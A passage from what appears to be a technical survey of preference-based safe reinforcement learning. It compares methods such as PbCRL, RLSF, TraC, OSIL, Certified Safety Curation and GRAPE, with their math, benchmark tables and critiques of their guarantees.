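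Li and colleagues prove that the dead zone gives unsafe trajectories higher learned costs and so puts more of the distribution in the right tail. Their proof covers only the safety term and assumes that training can adjust each trajectory's cost freely. It does not show that the unsafe costs take on the shape of the true distribution. If episode D had 25 collisions instead of 90, the true average would be 13.75 and the policy would be safe, but the ranking and labels would be identical. The dead zone does not help to separate these two cases, though adding up costs over steps may, since 90 collisions involve more dangerous steps than 25.

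The third term subtracts the variance of the learned costs in a batch, divided by the entropy of the batch's preference labels and multiplied by a small weight. Li and colleagues call this a signal-to-noise ratio. The entropy depends only on the labels, so the term simply rewards the cost model for spreading out its scores. If all trajectories have nearly the same cost, the policy gets little guidance about which behaviour to avoid. The supporting proof shows that more variance raises the upper bound on the size of the policy's cost gradient, which permits a stronger signal but does not guarantee one.

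### Offline pre-training and online fine-tuning

Each PbCRL run in the simulator uses 20,000 labelled queries. The cost model learns from 18,000 of them before policy training starts, with the dead zone fixed. The policy then trains with PPO-Lag (proximal policy optimisation with a Lagrange multiplier on the learned cost). The evaluator periodically labels a small batch of the policy's own trajectories, up to a total of 2,000 queries, and the cost model trains again on the enlarged dataset.

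Fine-tuning matters because the policy soon produces behaviour that was rare in the original data. On the two tasks that Li and colleagues tested, fine-tuning brought PbCRL's cost under the limit, from 22.7 to 18.5 where the limit was 20 and from 37.5 to 34.9 where it was 35.

The online stage also adjusts the dead zone. PbCRL changes $w$ to bring the share of trajectories that the cost model labels unsafe closer to the share that the evaluator labels unsafe. This can correct a model that labels too many or too few trajectories unsafe, but it can't detect the error in the robot example. There, the model and the evaluator both label one episode in four unsafe, so the shares already match even though the average is wrong. The published update rule is incomplete because it takes a gradient with respect to $w$ of a count that does not contain $w$, so the code must use some further approximation.

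Li and colleagues prove that PbCRL converges to a policy that is locally optimal under the learned constraint, which may differ from the true one. The cost model learns fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest, so the proof can analyze each as if the faster ones had already converged. It assumes smooth objectives, learning rates that shrink at suitably different speeds, and a cost model that stays close to a stable solution. The proof doesn't depend on the dead zone, so a plain Bradley–Terry cost model would have the same guarantee and could still produce the unsafe button-pressing policy.

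### RLSF: a yes-or-no cost for every state

An earlier method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), errs in the opposite direction. Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024), in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, ask an evaluator to label a segment unsafe if it contains any unsafe state. They assume that each state-action pair has a true cost of 0 or 1 and that the designer knows how much total cost is acceptable.

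The difficulty is finding the states responsible for an unsafe label. A segment is safe only if all its states are, so its probability of being safe is the product of theirs. Over 1,000 states with a probability of 99% each, the product is about 0.00004, and training on such tiny numbers is unstable. RLSF instead gives every state the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier. If a state occurs $n_s$ times in safe segments and $n_u$ times in unsafe ones, the best estimate of its probability of being safe is

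$$p=\frac{n_s}{n_s+n_u}.$$

States with $p$ below one half get a cost of 1. A truly unsafe state never occurs in a safe segment, so its $p$ is 0. But a harmless stretch of road before a dangerous junction might occur in 30 safe segments and 50 unsafe ones. Its $p$ is 0.375, so RLSF wrongly gives it a cost of 1.

These mistakes can only raise the estimated cost. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy that meets the limit on learned costs also meets the true limit, provided that the feedback covers every state and the classifier reaches the best estimate. However, the overestimated costs make the policy too cautious. This problem gets worse with longer segments and disappears only when the evaluator labels states one at a time.

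Chirra and colleagues used single-state labels for driving and the tasks with small obstacles, and whole-episode labels for the other tasks. As in PbCRL's control experiments, a program generated the labels from the true cost function. To reduce labelling, RLSF shows the evaluator only trajectories with enough states unlike those already labelled. On seven of 11 robot tasks, RLSF reached about 80% or more of the return of the best PPO-Lag run that used the true costs.

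### Returns and true costs

Li and colleagues compared PbCRL with RLSF and an adapted Safe RLHF, which trains PPO-Lag on a plain Bradley–Terry cost model. Gong and colleagues' adaptation of Safe RLHF used a different policy algorithm. As an oracle, Li and colleagues also ran PPO-Lag on the true costs, which preference methods can't access in practice. Each entry in the table gives the raw return and the true cost, averaged over five random seeds.

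| Task (cost limit) | Oracle | PbCRL | RLSF | Adapted Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah (5) | 2,619 / 4.8 | 2,367 / 4.7 | 2,084 / 3.3 | 2,494 / 5.6 |
| Walker (5) | 3,057 / 4.9 | 2,659 / 4.6 | 2,415 / 3.7 | 2,807 / 4.9 |
| Humanoid (5) | 5,876 / 5.0 | 5,247 / 4.9 | 4,816 / 4.1 | 5,948 / 5.9 |
| Goal (20) | 23.5 / 20.7 | 23.4 / 18.5 | 5.8 / 8.2 | 24.3 / 27.0 |
| Push (35) | 4.8 / 36.2 | 3.2 / 34.9 | 1.1 / 20.1 | 4.1 / 41.9 |
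| Button (40) | 9.0 / 38.3 | 8.7 / 37.5 | −2.0 / 4.3 | 9.0 / 50.8 |

PbCRL kept its average cost within the limit on all six tasks. It earned almost as much reward as the oracle on Goal and Button, about 10% to 13% less on the three runners, and a third less on Push. The adapted Safe RLHF exceeded the limit by 12% to 35% on five tasks. On the sixth, the walker, it stayed within the limit and earned more reward than PbCRL.

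PbCRL's safety margins are small. On Button, its average cost was only 2.5 below the limit and varied by about 5.7, so some runs probably exceeded the limit. When Li and colleagues set the limit at 20 for every task, PbCRL's average cost slightly exceeded it on the half cheetah and Push.

RLSF was safe on every task but achieved very little on the three navigation tasks. Li and colleagues attribute this to its overestimated costs, which averaged about 90 on Goal when the true cost was 8. In Chirra and colleagues' own experiments, though, RLSF earned a reward of 24.7 on the point robot's goal task at a cost of 35, compared with a reward of 26.2 for the best oracle run. That test had a looser cost limit of 40 and a label for every state. The newer comparison therefore shows that RLSF performs poorly with coarse labels, but not that it fails with fine ones.

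The dead zone accounts for most of PbCRL's safety. On Goal, widening it from 0 to 1 reduced the cost from 28.1 to 18.5, while the return fell only from 24.6 to 23.4. A width of 2 reduced the cost further to 16.5 and the return to 22.5. The variance bonus mainly improved the return. Removing it lowered the return from 23.4 to 20.7 and left the final cost almost unchanged. Making its weight ten times larger made training unstable.

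Choosing the width is harder without the true costs. Li and colleagues justify a width of 1 partly because it brings the distribution of learned costs closest to the true distribution, which a designer who needs PbCRL cannot measure. They also report that a stricter limit made the adapted Safe RLHF safer, but its balance of return and cost was worse than PbCRL's.

In two simulated driving tasks with a cost limit of 0.1, PbCRL had a return of 36.4 and a cost of 0.07 when avoiding a blocked road, and 51.4 and 0.08 when changing lanes. Li and colleagues report that the adapted Safe RLHF exceeded the limit on both tasks and that RLSF earned lower returns. Long-tailed costs don't readily explain PbCRL's advantage here. On the blocked road, its learned costs were about as far from the true distribution as the plain model's, with distances of 5.9 and 6.0, compared with 16.8 and 42.7 on Goal.

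The experiments also give PbCRL better data than a real project would have. Its offline trajectories came from an agent trained with PPO-Lag, which itself needs a cost function, and the main results use error-free preference labels. When Li and colleagues corrupted some of the labels, they reported how far the learned costs deviated from the true ones, but not whether the resulting policies stayed safe.

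### Preferences with reasons in a learned simulator

*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) introduces DROPJ, a method that learns a single reward that includes safety, without a separate cost function or limit. It uses real human judgements and avoids running an untrained policy in the real environment.

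DROPJ first uses recorded episodes to train a world model, a neural network that predicts what the camera will show after each action. A person then drives in this learned simulator for a few minutes, deliberately visiting both safe and dangerous situations. Short clips from these drives form the pairs for comparison.

For each pair of clips, the person says whether each is safe and, if both are, chooses the better one. The safety answers are the justification. If exactly one clip is safe, the reward model is trained to prefer it with 100% probability. If both are safe, the target is 75% for the better clip, and if both are unsafe, it is 50% for each.

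Unlike ordinary comparisons, these targets give some information about how much better one clip is than another. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 75% preference corresponds to a score gap of about 1.1, while no finite gap corresponds to 100%. Training therefore limits the score gap for better driving but keeps widening the gap between safe and unsafe clips. The targets give no information about degrees of danger, because a brief touch of the grass and a long excursion onto it both count as unsafe.

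At deployment, the controller generates random sequences of actions, uses the world model to predict where each leads, and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. It carries out the first few actions and then plans again.

Kazantzidis and colleagues tested DROPJ on Car Racing, a game in which a car must cover a winding track without driving onto the grass. They recorded 600 episodes for the world model. A user spent five minutes driving in the learned simulator and about 66 minutes answering 500 queries. Over ten test episodes per method, the car trained with DROPJ drove on the grass significantly less than one trained with the same method without justifications. It also earned significantly less reward than one trained with the version that allowed ties, because it slowed down for bends.

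A second person labelled the same pairs, and the resulting controller scored 2,086 without touching the grass. A standard algorithm that trained in the real environment with the true reward scored about 2,800 but spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass while learning.

When both labellers answered a pair containing an unsafe clip, they disagreed only 2% of the time, compared with 23% for pairs of safe clips. People may therefore judge danger more consistently than quality, at least when the danger is as visible as grass. Mistakes about danger were also more harmful. DROPJ still performed well when Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted 60% of the answers about safe pairs, but it failed once more than 15% of the answers involving unsafe clips were wrong.

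In a harder version with potholes and other cars, the person named the most serious hazard in each pair, and each hazard had its own weight. Giving slightly less weight to grass than to potholes made the car avoid potholes more carefully but drive on the grass more often. Giving less weight to collisions with other cars had the side effect that some collisions knocked the car into potholes.

The world model made training safe but not data collection, because the recordings must include failures or controlled unsafe episodes for the model to predict danger. The model's errors also affect the controller. When Kazantzidis and colleagues cut the recordings from 600 to 25, the car still drove fairly well, but with ten it could not plan. Performance also fell sharply when they changed the colours of both the road and the grass.

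### What the extra stage buys and what it costs

A separate cost function lets training measure the policy's own behaviour against a limit, whereas PreSa's required safety level applies to how well the policy classifies recorded segments. RLSF's limit is an explicit count of unsafe steps, so a designer can change it from 40 to 20 without new labels. PbCRL's limit is implicit in the evaluator's judgements and is always 0 on a scale without units, so changing it to a chosen number of collisions requires new safety labels.

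Chemingui, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *SteinGate* that a policy can meet a correct limit on average cost and still cause rare disasters. The designer would have to constrain something other than the average to prevent them, since a better cost model would not solve this problem.

A learned cost function can also be reused to train a different robot. Chirra and colleagues learned costs from a simple point robot and used them to train a robot with a different body, called Doggo, without further feedback. They left out information about the robot's own body so that the costs depended only on its surroundings. On the goal task, Doggo had a return of 1.20 and a cost of 37.3 when trained with the transferred costs, compared with 1.45 and 40.9 when trained with the true ones. The cost limit was 40. A policy from PREFINE or PreSa could not be transferred to another body in this way, because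 it outputs commands for particular motors. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, pursue a related kind of reuse by trying to extract the safety standards that people with different goals share and apply them to new tasks.

Errors in the learned cost, however, carry over to the policy. Gong and colleagues designed PreSa without learned rewards or costs because such errors accumulate over long control tasks. Reinforcement learning can make the problem worse because it favours behaviour with high reward and low learned cost, including behaviour whose true cost the model has underestimated. PbCRL's online labels can correct some of these errors, but only after the policy has acted on them.

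PbCRL and RLSF also have to run policies that are still learning, and these will usually break the limit. That is acceptable in a simulator, but a project without one would need to build a world model or accept real violations. Labelling PbCRL's 20,000 queries would also take about 44 hours at the 7.9 seconds per query that Kazantzidis and colleagues measured. It would probably take longer, because that measurement used clips of only 20 steps and PbCRL's judgements cover whole trajectories.

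## Learning from trajectories sorted into safe and unsafe

Labeling a whole recording as safe or unsafe takes a person less effort than ranking clips or designing a cost function. PREFINE turns these labels into pairs of actions. Other methods use the sorted recordings without fitting the policy to pairs, and most differ in how they use the unsafe recordings.

SafeDICE (Jang et al., 2023) starts from a few demonstrations labelled unsafe and a large unlabelled mix. As Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) describe it in *OSIL*, the method trains a network to tell the unsafe demonstrations from the mix, then uses the network's output to work out how much of each action in the mix comes from safe behaviour. Suppose 40% of the mix is unsafe, and an action makes up 1% of the mix but 2% of the unsafe demonstrations. Unsafe uses of that action then make up 0.4 × 2% = 0.8% of the mix, or four fifths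 of the action's occurrences. SafeDICE would copy this action with a fifth of the weight it gives an action that never appears in the unsafe demonstrations. The full method also accounts for the states each action leads to.

The subtraction assumes that everything in the mix is either clearly safe or clearly unsafe. A mildly dangerous manoeuvre is therefore treated as safe if it is rare in the unsafe demonstrations. In Burnwal and colleagues' tests, SafeDICE behaved much like a policy cloned from the whole mix on most tasks, although it was safe on 10 of 12 tasks in Verma and colleagues' benchmark.

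### TraC: the policy as its own classifier

Before PreSa, Gong and colleagues proposed TraC (contrastive trajectory classification) in *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification*. TraC needs the total return and total cost of each recorded trajectory, but not the cost of each step.

It first separates the trajectories into safe and unsafe at the cost threshold, then ranks the safe ones by return. The desirable set is the top part of this ranking. The undesirable set contains every unsafe trajectory and, in some settings, the bottom part of the safe ones. In Safety Gymnasium, the top half of the safe trajectories is desirable, and the bottom half, which is safe but slow, is undesirable. In MetaDrive, the top quarter of the safe trajectories is desirable, and the other three quarters are left out of training.

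TraC gives more weight to desirable trajectories with higher returns. It weights all unsafe trajectories equally, because a high return does not make up for unsafe behavior. Both sets are fixed before training begins. TraC does not collect new labels or move trajectories between the sets during training, so it is not an active-relabelling method.

The classifier is the policy itself, not a separate network. Each trajectory gets the same score as in contrastive preference learning (CPL), $\psi_\theta(\tau)=\alpha H_\theta(\tau)$, the discounted sum of its log-ratios times a constant. With $y_\tau=1$ for a desirable trajectory, $y_\tau=0$ for an undesirable one and $w_\tau$ for the combined weight, the loss is

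$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_\tau\Big[w_\tau\, y_\tau\log\sigma(\psi_\theta(\tau))+w_\tau\,(1-y_\tau)\log\big(1-\sigma(\psi_\theta(\tau))\big)\Big].$$

This is the standard loss for a binary classifier. A score of 1 means a 73% probability that the trajectory is desirable. If it is desirable, the loss before weighting is 0.31, and the gradient pushes the score up at 27% of its maximum strength. If it is undesirable, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient pushes the score down at 73% of its maximum strength. Since the score consists of the policy's own log-probabilities, learning to classify trajectories changes the policy directly, without a separate step to convert scores into actions.

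In TraC, unlike in direct preference optimisation, making a desirable trajectory less probable always raises the loss. This may be why TraC works without a separate imitation term like PREFINE's. The logistic function also limits the push away from unsafe trajectories. Simply minimising their log-probability could go on forever, because a log-probability has no lower bound.

Like PREFINE, TraC applies a trajectory's label to every action in it, whether or not that action was harmful. In MetaDrive, it trains on segments a quarter as long as the full drive, but each segment still gets the full drive's label.

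The paper tests TraC on all 38 DSRL tasks, with three cost thresholds and three random seeds for each.

| Simulator | Normalised reward / cost | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Gymnasium | 0.40 / 0.92 | 17 of 21 |
| Bullet Safety Gym | 0.61 / 0.55 | 8 of 8 |
| MetaDrive | 0.53 / 0.55 | 9 of 9 |

TraC was safe on 34 tasks in all, compared with 31 for PreSa, which learns only from labels and comparisons. TraC's driving results stand out because a policy cloned from all the safe drives earned a reward of only 0.18. Part of TraC's gain over that policy must come from choosing the best quarter of the safe drives, which any cloning method could also do. On three tasks, the team trained TraC on the desirable set alone. It still earned high rewards at fairly low costs, but adding the undesirable set gave the best results. Training on the undesirable set alone mostly produced policies that earned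 very little reward, and on AntCircle the policy was also very unsafe.

The four unsafe tasks were the two harder car circles (CarCircle1 and CarCircle2 in Safety Gymnasium), the swimmer and the half cheetah. The half cheetah scored 0.96 in reward and 2.5 in cost, meaning it exceeded the speed limit in roughly 86 of every 1,000 steps. Cloning the safe data is the better choice for this robot.

Like PreSa, TraC starts with a policy cloned from the entire dataset. Without this pre-training, its average reward in Bullet Safety Gym fell from 0.61 to 0.12 and its average cost rose from 0.52 to 2.71. Replacing the reference policy in the loss with a constant left the reward at 0.61 and raised the cost only to 0.99, almost entirely because of AntCircle. The cloned policy therefore seems to help more by giving training a competent start than by keeping the policy close to the data.

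The designer can also change the relative weight of the desirable and undesirable trajectories. In a test on three tasks, raising the ratio of desirable to undesirable weight from 0.25 to 2 reduced the reward, for example from 0.74 to 0.66 on one driving task. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* attributes this to desirable trajectories getting less weight at a higher ratio, but the paper's own formula gives them more, so the cause of the lower reward is unclear.

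### OSIL: imitation corrected by a learned cost

OSIL uses the same kind of data as SafeDICE but allows trajectories of any cost in the mixed set. It learns from 50 "non-preferred" trajectories, which earned a high return but far exceeded the safety limit, and a large "union" set of high-return trajectories whose costs vary widely. It is given no rewards, costs or other labels. Burnwal and colleagues suggest that recordings of drivers running red lights could serve as the non-preferred set.

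A network first learns a cost between 0 and 1 for each state and action. Each training pair contains a non-preferred trajectory $\tau_N$ and a union trajectory $\tau_U$, and the network minimises $-\log\sigma(\hat C(\tau_N)-\hat C(\tau_U))$, where $\hat C$ is the discounted sum of the learned costs. This loss always treats the non-preferred trajectory as the more dangerous one, which is sometimes wrong because the union set contains equally dangerous trajectories, including the non-preferred ones themselves. The pairs are still right on average, which seems to be enough. A second loss trains the network to give similar representations to actions from the same five-step stretch. Removing it made the policies less safe on every task except the swimmer.

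A second network, the cost critic $Q_c(s,a)$, estimates how much learned cost will follow an action. The policy then minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D_U}\big[\log\pi(a|s)\big]+\mu\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[Q_c(s,\pi(s))\big],$$

where $D_U$ is the union set. The first term copies the recorded actions, and the second favours actions with a low predicted cost. Unlike PREFINE, OSIL does not know which trajectories are safe, so it copies them all and relies on the critic to remove the danger. As published, the formula evaluates the critic only in the starting states of episodes, where it would directly correct only the first action. The code presumably applies it to later states too.

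OSIL has no reward to maximise, so Burnwal and colleagues justify the imitation term with a bound on lost return. If the policy behind the union set earns $J_U$, a new policy earns at least

$$J_U-\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D_{\max}},$$

where $D_{\max}$ is the largest divergence between the two policies in any state and $\epsilon$ is the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action under the new policy. With their discount factor of 0.99, the fraction is 200 times $\epsilon$, so the bound promises little unless the policies are almost identical. Training also reduces the average divergence rather than the largest one, while the cost term pulls the policy away from the data on purpose. Copying high-return behaviour is a sensible way to keep reward, but the theorem does not guarantee how much OSIL keeps.

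The weight $\mu$ adapts during training:

$$\mu=\frac{\bar\mu}{\mathbb{E}\big[\exp\big(Q_c(s,a)-Q_c(s,\pi(s))\big)\big]}.$$

If the critic predicts 0.5 more cost for the policy's actions than for the recorded ones, $\mu$ is 1.65 times its base value $\bar\mu$, and if it predicts 0.5 less, $\mu$ is 0.61 times $\bar\mu$. Burnwal and colleagues derive this loss from a problem with a cost limit, but the loss doesn't include the limit, so the designer has to choose $\bar\mu$ instead. Unlike a Lagrange multiplier, OSIL's weight changes only with how safe the policy is relative to the recordings, many of which are dangerous, and it falls below its base value as soon as the policy is safer than they are. On PointCircle2, the results were sensitive to $\bar\mu$, but the adaptive weight still led to lower costs than a fixed one.

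The experiments cover six DSRL tasks. The table gives the average true costs of the two sets of recordings, and the results when OSIL used the true cost function instead of the learned one.

| Task | Mean cost: non-preferred / union | Learned totals match true ones | Effect of using true costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 616 / 125 | Yes | Almost none |
| Swimmer | 155 / 110 | Partly | Almost none |
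| Ant | 460 / 122 | Yes | Almost none |
| PointCircle2 | 248 / 130 | Yes | Better performance |
| PointGoal1 | 84 / 39 | Partly | More reward |
| PointButton1 | 169 / 85 | Partly | More reward |

Burnwal and colleagues report that, averaged over the six tasks, OSIL outperformed the best competing method by a factor of nearly 2.8 while keeping a high return. The competitors were a policy cloned from the union set, two methods that weight the cloned actions, and SafeDICE. On the walker, most of these competitors also became safe. OSIL's costs came close to those of a Constrained Decision Transformer that had access to the true rewards and costs.

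That is an impressive result for a method with so little information, but it does not show that OSIL meets the usual limits. Burnwal and colleagues scale cost from 0 for the transformer's cost to 1 for the maximum episode cost, so readers cannot tell from their scores where the DSRL threshold lies. The transformer itself is not always safe. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* reports that its normalised cost is 1.68 on PointButton1, 1.12 on PointGoal1 and 1.05 on PointCircle2.

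OSIL's safety also depends on the non-preferred trajectories it learns from. On PointCircle2, it gradually became less safe as the number of these trajectories fell to five. It still beat the other methods when 20% of them were mislabelled. But when the non-preferred set contained trajectories that were both dangerous and poor at the task, neither OSIL nor its competitors learned to be safe, since 50 examples cannot cover the many ways to fail.

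### Certified Safety Curation: checking the data before cloning it

In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) clean the training data and leave the training method unchanged. They use comparisons to rank the recordings by safety, keep the top of the ranking, check a random sample of it, and train a policy by behavior cloning on the recordings that remain.

The ranking comes from a network that gives each state a safety value. The network is trained on 1,000 comparisons of short segments under the Bradley–Terry model. A trajectory's score is the average value of its states. Individual values are noisy because the comparisons constrain only sums over segments, but averaging over hundreds of states cancels much of the noise.

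Haroon and Fleming keep or discard whole trajectories instead of reweighting individual actions. They support this choice with the example of a corridor with many steps, each offering a safe action and a risky one. A fifth of the recorded trajectories are safe throughout, and the rest take the safe action 70% of the time. This makes 76% of the actions at each step safe, so a policy cloned from all the trajectories has a 6% chance of getting through ten steps without a risky action and almost no chance of getting through 100. Giving safe actions 20 times the weight of risky ones raises the proportion to 98.4% per step, but the cloned policy completes 100 steps safely only 21% of the time. Cloning only the fully safe trajectories solves the problem for a corridor of any length, as long as the data contains some.

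Real tasks are less clear-cut, because states partly reflect earlier actions. Still, weighting single actions by the true costs gave the half cheetah a cost of 235, against a limit of 20. On two navigation tasks, no version of this weighting met the limit.

### The finite-population test

The designer still has to decide how far down the ranking to keep trajectories. A labeller looks at 200 trajectories drawn at random from the whole dataset and marks only whether each one exceeded the cost limit. Some of the 200 fall within the part the designer would like to keep, and their labels can be used to estimate what fraction of that part stayed within the limit.

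Suppose a selection contains $N$ trajectories, of which the labeller has seen $m$ and found $k$ unsafe. The designer will tolerate up to 25% unsafe trajectories, and $K$ is the smallest number that would exceed this share. If the selection really contained $K$ unsafe trajectories, the chance of finding $k$ or fewer among the $m$ would be

$$p=\sum_{i=0}^{k}\frac{\binom{K}{i}\binom{N-K}{m-i}}{\binom{N}{m}} .$$

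More than $K$ unsafe trajectories would make such a clean sample even less likely. If $p$ is 10% or less, the selection passes.

In a selection of 20 trajectories, five unsafe ones are acceptable and six are too many, so $K=6$. The labeller has seen eight of the 20 and found none unsafe. With six unsafe trajectories among the 20, this would happen with probability

$$\binom{14}{8}\Big/\binom{20}{8}=\frac{3{,}003}{125{,}970}\approx2.4\%,$$

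and the selection passes. If one of the eight had been unsafe, $p$ would be 18.7% and the selection would fail, although one in eight is only half the permitted share. A sample of eight is too small to rule out bad luck.

The formula is exact because the dataset is finite and its size is known. It holds regardless of how costs are distributed or how good the ranking is. If the ranking is poor, the selections fail the test rather than giving false assurance.

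The procedure first tests the safest 15% of the dataset. If that passes, it tests slightly larger selections, up to 70%, stopping at the first failure and certifying the last selection that passed. It can test up to 12 selections without correcting for repeated attempts, because it can certify a bad selection only if the first bad one in the sequence passes, and the chance of that is at most 10%.

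If even the safest 15% fails, the procedure certifies nothing. It then uses the same 200 labels to compute a cautious lower bound on the share of the dataset that is safe, clones that share of the ranking, and clearly marks the result as uncertified.

### What the certificate covers

Over the random choice of the 200 trajectories, the procedure has at most a 10% chance of certifying a selection in which more than 25% of the trajectories are unsafe. This guarantee covers only the training data and does not limit how often a policy cloned from the selection will break the safety limit. It also requires the 200 labels to be correct.

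The 10% limit applies to the chance that the procedure issues a certificate and the certificate is wrong. It does not mean that 90% of issued certificates are right, and where certificates are rare, most of them can be wrong. Haroon and Fleming redrew the 200 labels 2,000 times for each task and each of several rankings. On PointGoal1, the procedure issued a certificate in 65% of draws, and 7% of those certificates were wrong. On PointGoal2, it issued one in 5% of draws, and all of them were wrong. Both results satisfy the guarantee. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend reporting a certificate with an estimate of how often the procedure would issue one.

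How often a certificate is issued depends on the share of unsafe trajectories at the top of the ranking. More labels help only if that share is below the target. Halving the gap between the two roughly triples the number of labels needed for a 50% chance of a certificate. On PointGoal1, a 90% chance would take about 360 labels.

### Rewards and costs after curation

The table gives raw returns and costs on 15 DSRL tasks. The cost limit is 20 for the five runners and 25 for the others. On the four tasks with a certificate, Haroon and Fleming also discarded the lower-return half of the selection before cloning.

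| Task | Clone of all data: return / cost | After curation: return / cost | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah | 2,596 / 106 | 2,124 / 3 | Yes |
| Walker | 2,698 / 10 | 2,661 / 1 | Yes |
| Ant | 2,876 / 175 | 2,499 / 1 | No |
| Hopper | 993 / 131 | 998 / 3 | No |
| Swimmer | 120 / 92 | 116 / 59 | No |
| CarGoal1 | 15.6 / 22.4 | 8.5 / 7.9 | Yes |
| CarGoal2 | 6.0 / 38.5 | 3.7 / 19.4 | No |
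| PointGoal1 | 17.5 / 36.9 | 7.2 / 8.7 | Yes |
| PointGoal2 | 15.0 / 76.6 | 6.2 / 20.8 | No |
| PointButton1 | 7.5 / 50.9 | −0.1 / 14.3 | No |
| PointButton2 | 11.7 / 66.6 | 4.4 / 28.4 | No |
| CarButton1 | −3.1 / 43.4 | 1.0 / 14.6 | No |
| CarButton2 | −4.1 / 45.2 | −0.9 / 19.1 | No |
| PointCircle1 | 52.5 / 156.0 | 33.2 / 17.5 | No |
| PointCircle2 | 42.0 / 158.8 | 35.8 / 87.2 | No |

Curation kept the average cost within the limit on 12 of the 15 tasks, the same number as a policy cloned from all the truly safe trajectories. The runners lost at most 18% of their return, but the goal tasks lost between 39% and 59%, and on PointButton1 the robot became safe by making no progress on the task. Curation also met a limit of 10 on all five Bullet Safety Gym tasks tested, but the drone's return on DroneRun fell from 383 to 42.

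The certificate contributed less to these results than readers might expect from the method's name. Eight of the 12 safe policies came from selections that the procedure did not certify. Even on the four certified tasks, a fresh set of 200 labels would produce a certificate only 24% to 65% of the time.

Training on mostly safe trajectories does not ensure a safe policy. For the swimmer, only 14.5% of the selected trajectories were unsafe, well under the target, yet the clone's cost was almost three times the limit. A larger selection from the same ranking lowered the cost to 15, so the cautious fallback had probably left too little data to copy well. On PointButton2 and PointCircle2, even a clone of the truly safe trajectories broke the limit, so no choice of threshold could have helped.

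Someone has to run a policy to say anything reliable about it. Haroon and Fleming ran each policy for 2,000 more episodes and certified that its average cost was within the limit on ten of the 15 tasks, with 90% confidence for each policy. They also estimated that, pooled over all tasks, at most about 22% of episodes exceed the limit, compared with 63% for policies cloned from all the data.

CPL, trained directly on the same safety comparisons, stayed within the limit on only four of the 15 tasks. A classifier trained only on the 200 labels produced safe clones on 11. Most of the safety therefore comes from selecting whole trajectories and cloning them, and the comparisons add little beyond leaving the 200 labels free for the test. A program generated all the comparisons and labels from the true costs. When Haroon and Fleming flipped 30% of the comparisons, the rankings became less accurate,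 but false certificates stayed within the 10% limit.

A certified dataset can also serve other training methods. Haroon and Fleming retrained the Constrained Decision Transformer on three certified selections for each of the four tasks, and all 36 runs were safe. On CarGoal1, training on the main selection cut its cost from 36.9 to 6.8, but also its return from 26.1 to 7.5. When they relaxed the target to 40% unsafe trajectories, the transformer exceeded the cost limit on at least one selection for every navigation task, while a plain clone stayed safe on 22 of 24 selections. The transformer targets high returns, and the unsafe trajectories in a mixed dataset often have the highest.

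## Trajectory preferences for robot arms and self-driving cars

PREFINE, PreSa and the methods that sort recordings each train a small network for one simulated robot. Many robotics researchers now start from large pre-trained policies instead. One kind, the vision-language-action model, takes a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and outputs commands for a robot arm. Developers train these models mainly by behaviour cloning on demonstrations.

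High success rates can hide unsafe behaviour in these models. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 of them in simulation against limits such as 200 newtons of contact force and 5 millimetres of movement for objects the robot should leave alone. On tabletop tasks, 15 policies succeeded more than 90% of the time but broke at least one limit in 18% to 28% of episodes. In kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful episodes broke a limit.

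### GRAPE: ranking a robot's own attempts

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GRAPE*, fine-tuned OpenVLA, an open-source model with 7 billion parameters, on pairs of whole trajectories. OpenVLA divides the range of each motor command into 256 bins and picks a bin the way a language model picks the next word, as Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* This makes its action probabilities easy to compute.

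GRAPE's loss is the same as that of contrastive preference learning, except that it adds a reference policy and omits discounting. Zhang and colleagues derive it differently, by treating a whole trajectory as one answer to the instruction. Both trajectories in a pair start with the objects in the same places, so they share a normalising term, which cancels. The derivation assumes that the policy controls its entire trajectory, so it is exact only if the environment is deterministic.

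AI models produce the preferences. One model divides the task into stages, such as grasping a grape, moving it to a bowl and dropping it. Another finds the important points in the image, and GPT-4o writes a short program that computes a cost for each stage. In the published safety example, the cost for the grasping stage is 0 if the gripper is above the grape and 1 if it isn't. While the arm moves, the cost rises as the gripper gets too close to an obstacle. For a different goal, GPT-4o writes different costs, such as the length of the path.

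The score of a trajectory combines these costs with two other terms:

$$\text{score}(\tau)=0.01\,\log\pi(\tau)+0.01\,e^{-(C_1+\dots+C_S)}+2\,I(\tau).$$

Here $\log\pi(\tau)$ is the model's log-probability for the trajectory, $C_1$ to $C_S$ are the stage costs, and $I(\tau)$ is 1 if the robot completed the task and 0 otherwise. If the costs are never negative, as in the published safety example, the safety term adds at most 0.01, while success adds 2. Zhang and colleagues say the weights make the three terms contribute comparably, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. They also say they emphasised safety by lowering a threshold for collision costs, but the formula contains no threshold. It is therefore unclear how much safety influenced the rankings.

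For each task, the robot makes five attempts, and the attempts with the highest and lowest scores form a pair. The real-arm dataset contained 30 trajectories from 75 attempts at 15 tasks, presumably one pair per task. The fine-tuned model can then make new attempts for another round. GRAPE is not an offline method, because the robot must collide with things before training can discourage collisions.

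### Fewer collisions and more completed tasks

Zhang and colleagues tested GRAPE in simulation and on a physical Franka arm. Both tests were closed-loop, so each action changed the policy's next observation. The table compares the model before preference training with two versions of GRAPE, one trained to complete tasks and one trained for safety.

| Model | Real arm: collision rate / success rate (%) | Simulation: collision rate / success rate (%) |
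|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 53.3 / 34.6 | 66.5 / 27.5 |
| GRAPE, task completion | 38.6 / 58.5 | 59.5 / 42.5 |
| GRAPE, safety | 29.8 / 54.3 | 46.0 / 37.0 |

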